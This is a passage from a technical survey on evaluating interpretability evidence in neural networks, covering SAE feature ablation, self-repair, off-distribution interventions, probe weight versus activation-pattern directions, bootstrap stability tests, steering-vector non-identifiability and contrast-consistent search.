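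Features tied to a single word do better on this test. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed such features from six language models and measured the change in the model's score for each feature's word. In 178 of 208 layers, the score fell significantly more than when they removed control features with similar coefficients. Most effects were small. For features that respond to ordinary nouns, the average change was −0.063, which lowers the odds of the word by about 6%. Removing features from late layers lowered the word's score most, while removing them from early layers disrupted the following layers more. An evaluator who looks only at the final score for one word will therefore undervalue early features.

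### Redundancy and self-repair

A network may use information and still give the same output after that information is removed from one place, because another copy remains. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation (y, y) with a probe that reads the first number. Deleting that number gives (0, y). If the later layers use the first number, the output collapses, and if they use the second, the output stays the same. In both cases a new probe can still read *y*, so the experiment hasn't shown whether the network needs *y*.

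Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on tasks such as parity, which requires tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In one network, a probe's accuracy was 0.987, and after Jiang deleted that probe's direction, a new probe reached 0.988. On parity and one other task, deleting a single direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done. This removed 78 to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while deleting equally many random directions removed at most 4%.

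Repeated deletion also has limits. On a bracket-counting task, Jiang had to delete 100 of 128 dimensions, but deleting 100 random ones caused a loss of 31 to 64%, so Jiang compared targeted and random deletion at 32 directions. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read. For a feature without a name, the evaluator can use the feature's own on-off activity as the label, delete directions until no new probe can predict that label, and then measure the KL divergence.

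Cho and colleagues looked for copies by removing a word's feature and estimating the word's rank directly from the altered activation. For SAEs from the LlamaScope collection, the rank stayed within twice its old value for 96 to 98% of features, compared with 62 to 71% for GemmaScope SAEs on the Gemma 2 models. When the rank stays close to its old value, other directions may also carry the word, or the feature may have been too weak to matter. The collections cover different networks, so the gap can't be attributed to the SAEs alone.

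Later layers can also compensate for a removal, which researchers call self-repair. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rushing and Nanda, who removed attention heads and found that later components made up for part of the lost effect, by an amount that varied between inputs. If a feature adds 3 to a word's score, and a later layer adds 2 more than usual after the feature is removed, the measured effect is only 1. Removing the feature while keeping the later layers' outputs fixed at their original values would give the full 3. But this also blocks any effect the feature has through those layers, so the evaluator should report both results.

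### Effects that the network never shows by itself

Interventions can also overstate use. In an example Hu and colleagues give from neuroscience, suddenly silencing one brain region stops a zebra finch from singing, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. The sudden change disrupts other circuits, so the experiment exaggerates the region's role.

An unusual activation can trigger a pathway in a neural network that is normally idle. Suppose an input *x* produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is the third number plus twice the second. The first number has no effect, and the second is always zero, so the output normally equals the third. If we take the activation for an input of 1 and replace its value along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) with the value from an input of 3, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output changes from 1 to 3,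 the same as for an input of 3. The swap has this effect only through the second number, which never varies in normal operation, so its apparent success doesn't show that the network normally uses this direction.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts how Makelov and colleagues described this problem and Wu and colleagues disputed that it is common in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports unusual activations across a wide range of intervention methods, though some of these activations do not undermine the conclusion.

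An evaluator can check for them with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation *a* lies from the mean μ relative to the covariance Σ:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

If an activation has two independent components with mean zero and standard deviations of 10 and 1, then (10, 0) has a distance of 1 and (0, 10) has a distance of 10. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags altered activations with a distance above 2. Taken literally, that threshold is too strict for a large layer, because a typical activation with *n* dimensions has a distance of about √n, or 28 for 768 dimensions. It is safer to measure the distances of ordinary activations and flag altered ones whose distance exceeds nearly all of those.

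The distance can also be small for impossible activations. If the days of the week lie on a circle, the centre is the mean, so its distance is zero, even though no day lies there. The evaluator can check for this by also measuring how far the altered activation is from its nearest real neighbour.

The size of the change also matters. A very small change may stay on the plateau and have no visible effect, while the effect of a very large one is weak evidence that the network uses the feature in ordinary text, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Evaluators should therefore plot the response from zero up to the largest value the feature reaches on ordinary text. They should also check the sign. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an artificial test in which a learned direction pointed opposite to its true feature. Pushing it the wrong way drove the output below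 zero, where a ReLU cut it off, so the measured effect was exactly 0.

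## Judging the direction found by a probe

Unlike an SAE, a probe has its category fixed in advance by its labels, but even high accuracy doesn't determine a unique direction. With 64 training activations in 2,048 dimensions, a linear probe can separate almost any two groups perfectly, and infinitely many weight vectors give the same separation. An evaluator therefore has to choose which vector to test before running the other tests.

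### Weights and activation patterns

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is a signal *s* plus some noise *n*, and the second is the same noise:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where the signal s is 1 for French text and −1 for other text, and n is noise. The best probe weights are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. But the signal lies along (1, 0), since replacing other text with French text moves the activation by (2, 0) on average. The cosine between the two directions is 1/√2, or about 0.71, because the probe needs the second weight to cancel the noise. If x₂ were n/10 instead, the best weights would be (1, −10) and the cosine would be about 0.10.

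Neuroscientists who decode brain recordings have the same problem, and *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives almost the same example for two brain connections. The usual correction, which Haufe and colleagues published in 2014, turns the weights into an activation pattern:

a = Σ w

Here *w* is the weight vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of *a* is the covariance between one activation number and the probe's score, so the entry is zero for a number that the probe uses only to cancel noise. If the noise in the example has variance 4, the rows of Σ are (5, 4) and (4, 4), and Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0).

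| Vector | How to get it | Value in the example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Train the probe | (1, −1) | Reading the property from an activation |
| Activation pattern | Multiply the covariance by the weights | (1, 0) | Finding how activations change with the property |
| Difference of class means | Subtract one class's average activation from the other's | (2, 0) | The same, without training a probe |

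An SAE already keeps these roles apart in its encoder and decoder.

The choice of vector matters most in interventions. In the example, deleting the weight direction turns both numbers into n + s/2, so the activation still carries the signal. Deleting the direction (1, 0) instead leaves (0, n), which contains no signal. If deleting a probe's weight vector doesn't change the output, the property may still be present in the activation.

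### How far apart the vectors are in real models

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, work step by step through questions from 25 reasoning tasks. They copied activations from this reasoning, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled each activation by whether that run gave the correct answer. They trained 150 probes on these labels, one for each task at each of three late layers in each model. At the middle of the three layers, the probes ranked a successful activation above an unsuccessful one in 84% of cases for LLaMA and 80% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing.

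| Median cosine | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and difference of class means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |

A cosine of 0.30 is an angle of about 73 degrees, so the weights were a poor estimate of the direction along which the two classes differ, even though the probes worked.

The match of 0.99 is mostly a consequence of how probes are fitted. If a researcher fits a probe by least squares with no penalty, Σw equals the covariance between the activations and the label, which is always proportional to the difference of class means. Mehrafarin and Konstas used logistic probes with a penalty, so their match could have been worse. The result shows that the difference of means is a safe way to approximate the pattern, but it isn't independent evidence that either is correct.

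Either the probe's weights or the difference between the class means can be the better guide to a feature's direction. Suppose one number records whether a text is French and another records whether it mentions food, each as 1 or −1, and that 80% of the French texts and 20% of the others mention food. The class means differ by (2, 1.2), which has a cosine of only 0.86 with the French direction. The best weights are (1, 0), because the first number is enough to identify French texts, so here the weights are right and the difference of means includes some food. Balancing the two classes for food fixes this, but a researcher can balance only for things they have thought of. It is best to compute both vectors and look for an explanation when they disagree.

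### Bootstrap tests of the direction

The stability test for a probe replaces new seeds with new samples of the training data. The usual procedure is the bootstrap:

1. Draw a sample of the same size from the training examples, with replacement, so that some examples appear twice and others not at all.
2. Train a new probe on the sample.
3. Compute the cosine between its direction and the direction from the full training set.
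4. Repeat about 200 times and average the cosines.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applies this test to OLMo-2 1B, an open language model with 16 layers. The probes separated sentences about six kinds of moral concern, such as care or loyalty, from matched neutral sentences. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs in 2,048 dimensions. Over 200 resamples, the average cosine was 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six layers. In later layers it was above 0.80, the chosen threshold for stability, in nearly every case. Accuracy was close to perfect throughout, so it did not reveal this difference.

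The threshold is lenient because the two directions share most of their data. A resample of 32 pairs contains about 20 different pairs, all from the full set. If the pairs had nothing in common and the direction were just the average of their differences, a rough calculation shows that the resampled direction would still have a cosine of about 0.71 with the full one. The early layers were barely above this floor. On the same simple model, a bootstrap cosine of 0.80 corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.44 between directions from two separate sets of 32 pairs. An evaluator can measure the floor by swapping the labels within randomly chosen pairs and repeating the bootstrap, or avoid the overlap by training two probes on halves of the data that share no examples.

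Mehrafarin and Konstas checked stability by training each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 for the weights on LLaMA and 0.84 on Qwen, and 0.99 for the pattern on both. Any two versions shared three-quarters of their training questions, which inflates all these figures, but the pattern was clearly more stable than the weights.

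### Accurate probes with unstable directions

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. They trained probes to read properties of individual maze cells from one of the states, using five seeds and a different split of the mazes for each seed. The table gives the average cosine between the probes' weight vectors from different seeds.

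| Property of the cell | Accuracy | Cosine between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Is a wall | 100% | 0.79 |
| Is on the shortest route | 98.6% | 0.77 |
| Is open but off the route | 98.5% | 0.47 |
| Is a corner on the route | 81.0% | 0.19 |
| Is a junction | 77.8% | 0.07 |
| Is within five steps of the goal | 84.9% | 0.06 |
| Is a dead end | 83.5% | 0.02 |

Random directions in this 512-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of 0.035, so the dead-end directions agreed no better than chance. A researcher who trained only one probe would have had an accurate detector and no reason to doubt its direction. Some of the lower accuracies may come largely from guessing the more common answer, so an evaluator should always report the accuracy of guessing that answer every time. The instability also depends on which of the network's states the probe reads. In the other state, the junction probe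 reached 86.1% accuracy and its directions had a cosine of 0.70.

Sharing training data can make probe directions more similar. Rodrigues and Kang trained separate probes on Sudoku puzzles for digits repeated within a row, a column or a box. Within a seed, the three directions had cosines of about 0.95 with one another, but each had a cosine of only about 0.71 with the direction for the same property from another seed. If the 0.95 came only from the network, probes for the same property should be at least as similar across seeds as probes for different properties are within a seed. Some of the similarity therefore probably comes from the shared training cells.

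Rodrigues and Kang also deleted the probes' directions and found that this affected the puzzle solutions about as much as deleting random directions. They concluded that the network doesn't depend on the probes' directions. But they deleted weight vectors, so the information could have survived, as in the French example. Deleting the activation patterns instead would be a fairer test of whether the network uses the properties.

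### Testing a probe on new kinds of data

A direction can be stable because every sample of the training data has the same flaw, and only different data can reveal this. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each of their probes on the other 24 tasks. In both models, 587 of the 600 combinations scored above chance. On LLaMA, the average ranking score was 0.84 on a probe's own task, 0.71 on other tasks that needed the same type of reasoning, and 0.65 on the rest. Control probes, which could learn only how success varied with position in the reasoning, scored 0.52 on other tasks. So the probes detect some information that is common across tasks, but much of each probe's accuracy comes from information specific to its own task.

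A probe's transfer to new data is convincing only if those data separate the property from its likely confounds. For truth probes, one confound is frequency, because true statements are more common in text. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements. They chose which layers to read partly by holding out one dataset at a time and testing the probe on it. They acknowledge that the probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, instead of belief.

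They tested false claims that people once believed, such as the idea that an invisible aether carries light. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, these claims scored 0.43 after they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures. The fine-tuning had added only 0.05, so the claims scored about 0.38 before it. One would expect a score well above 0 if the probe partly measures familiarity, because many people have written these claims down. Another possible explanation is that the model is unsure about them.

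A probe may also fail to transfer between versions of a model. Sturgeon and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one that further training had made broadly misaligned, and found that their truth probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.58. They took this to mean that the truth direction had rotated, and trained a new probe for each model. But the probes trained on the ordinary model detected equal or larger shifts towards "true" in the misaligned models. The probe's weights may have changed partly because the noise they cancel had changed. Comparing activation patterns would help distinguish this from a change in how the model stores truth.

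### Many steering vectors, one behaviour

Researchers often support a claim about a direction by adding it to the activations and watching the model's behaviour change. A vector used this way is called a steering vector, and it is usually computed as the difference of class means. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that a vector's effect on behaviour doesn't establish what the vector represents, because many different vectors have the same effect. For example, a vector that makes a model more formal may not represent formality.

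For a small change, the output scores move by approximately

Δo = α J v

where *v* is the steering vector, α is its strength, and J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of each activation number on each output score. If v₀ is a vector that J turns into zero, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, and the two vectors produce the same output. Suppose the later layers read only the first of two activation numbers. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) then steer the model identically, although their cosine is only 0.20.

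Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether adding a random vector at right angles to a steering vector changes its effect. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they made the original vector by averaging the differences in middle-layer activations over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then steered the models with the original and altered vectors on 100 new prompts and used existing classifiers to score the trait in the responses. They compared the scores using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Over ten random vectors per trait, *d* averaged 0.119 on Llama and 0.131 on Qwen, below the conventional 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect.

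The cosine between the averaged difference and the direction in which the activations varied most ranged from −0.54 to +0.32 across the ten combinations of trait and model, but *d* was never above about 0.25.

The mathematical point is sound as far as it goes, but these experiments are weak evidence for it:

- The random vectors in the main test had a length of one, whatever the length of the steering vector. They may have been too short to matter.
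- A direction of greatest variation has no natural sign, so the method could just as easily have returned its opposite. If steering had strong effects, some of the ten vectors should have pushed the trait the wrong way. None stood out, which suggests that the measured effects were small, unless the researchers chose the signs.
- When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it changed the next-token scores a lot. The change was between 0.54 and 1.05 times as large as the one from the steering vector itself, so the vector was far from invisible to the later layers.
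- In one test on different kinds of prompts, *d* reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers.

The theory also needs vectors that J maps to zero on every prompt, even though J changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated how many such vectors exist from how activations varied over 200 prompts, but that variation can't span more than 200 dimensions in any network. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the directions in which activations hardly vary are the ones that J maps to zero.

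Even so, a steering experiment can show only that adding a vector makes a model more formal, not that this vector, out of all those with a similar effect, is the model's representation of formality. The second claim also needs evidence from the activations. In the example with (1, 0) and (1, 5), the two vectors have the same effect on the outputs, but only one matches the difference between activations from formal and informal text. Venkatesh and Kurapath's definition of equivalent vectors considers only outputs, so it leaves out this evidence. A careful evaluator would steer with several alternatives of equal length, compare each with no steering, and then check which one points along the difference between the activations.

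### Probes without labels

If labels bring in human categories, one response is to find a probe's direction without them. Burns and colleagues proposed the best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wanted to find out what a model takes to be true without first telling the probe which answers are correct:

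1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the activation for each version. Shift and rescale the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately, which removes most of the difference caused by the words themselves.
3. Train a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

The loss for each question is

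[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss rewards consistency, since a statement and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1. The second rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so the sign is chosen at the end using labels.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as having an even number of letters. A probe that gives 1 and 0 to the two versions of a question when the property holds, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't, has a loss of exactly zero. They also proved that for any CCS probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, there is a probe with the same loss that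 sorts them that way. These proofs concern only the loss. A linear probe may be unable to express most of these alternatives, and training may not find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

In one experiment, the language model Chinchilla 70B read film reviews, and the probes had to tell whether each review was positive. The researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data did no better than chance. The two standard methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

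Another experiment used a more natural distraction, a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have represented her opinion, since checking whether two words in the prompt matched would have worked as well.

A third experiment left the distraction implicit, using example answers in which Alice was wrong whenever a text was about a company. On new company texts, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give. The two standard methods mostly still gave the right answer, so the problem varies with the method and the data. The probes were also sensitive to wording. Adding an instruction to interpret questions literally raised their accuracy on a set of questions about common misconceptions.

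In all these experiments, a probe trained on labels worked well, so the network's activations contained information about the correct answer. The unlabelled methods found whatever difference was most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency rules to have a similar problem, because a simulated character's beliefs are consistent too. They recommend adding a known distraction to the prompts and checking whether the probe's predictions depend on it.

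A prominent difference may be the right thing to find if an evaluator wants to know how the network divides its inputs, and not specifically which statements it represents as true. But the prompts partly determine which differences are prominent. The difference between "Banana" and "Shed" was large in Chinchilla's activations because the researchers had put one of the two words in every prompt. A direction found by an unlabelled probe is therefore a candidate feature, just as an SAE feature is, and an evaluator should repeat the search with several prompt templates before testing it further.

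### Evidence about the network's own categories

A network may use the information a probe recovers but divide it into categories that are finer or coarser than the human one, or that only partly overlap with it. Comparing several sets of labels is therefore more informative than testing only one. The Othello probes described at the start did much better when the labels marked stones as belonging to the player to move or the opponent instead of as black or white. This is good evidence that the player-based categories are closer to the network's own, though an untested third set might fit better still.

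Comparing several probe directions can also test a human category scheme. Reblitz-Richardson's six categories came from Moral Foundations Theory, which puts care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another. All six probes were highly accurate, but their directions didn't form these groups at any layer. The most consistent pairing, found at 10 of the 16 layers, was care and sanctity, which the theory separates. The test couldn't have given statistically significant support for the theory, because six categories can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the lowest possible *p*-value was 0.10.

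Such comparisons depend heavily on the examples the researcher contrasts. The six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral properties such as tense and topic. Each of those probes had its own matched neutral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson instead contrasted six non-moral properties with one shared set of neutral sentences, the average cosine was 0.53, because the shared sentences created a common direction even though the properties had no category in common. The estimate also changed with the choice of vector, from 0.22 for probe weights to 0.41 for differences of class means.

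Labels taken from the network's behaviour come closer to the distinctions the network itself makes. Mehrafarin and Konstas labelled activations by whether they led to a correct answer, which nobody could tell from the text alone, although people still chose the questions and defined what counted as correct. Even with such labels, the average difference between two classes may not be what produces the behaviour. On LLaMA, turning the activation at the end of the prompt towards a direction built for that question raised accuracy from 46% to 85%, while turning it towards the average of these directions over a task left accuracy at 46%. The comparison is uneven, because the question-specific directions came from activations that had already produced the right answer, and the average discards information about the particular question. But it shows that a direction shared by a whole class can work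 poorly for individual questions.
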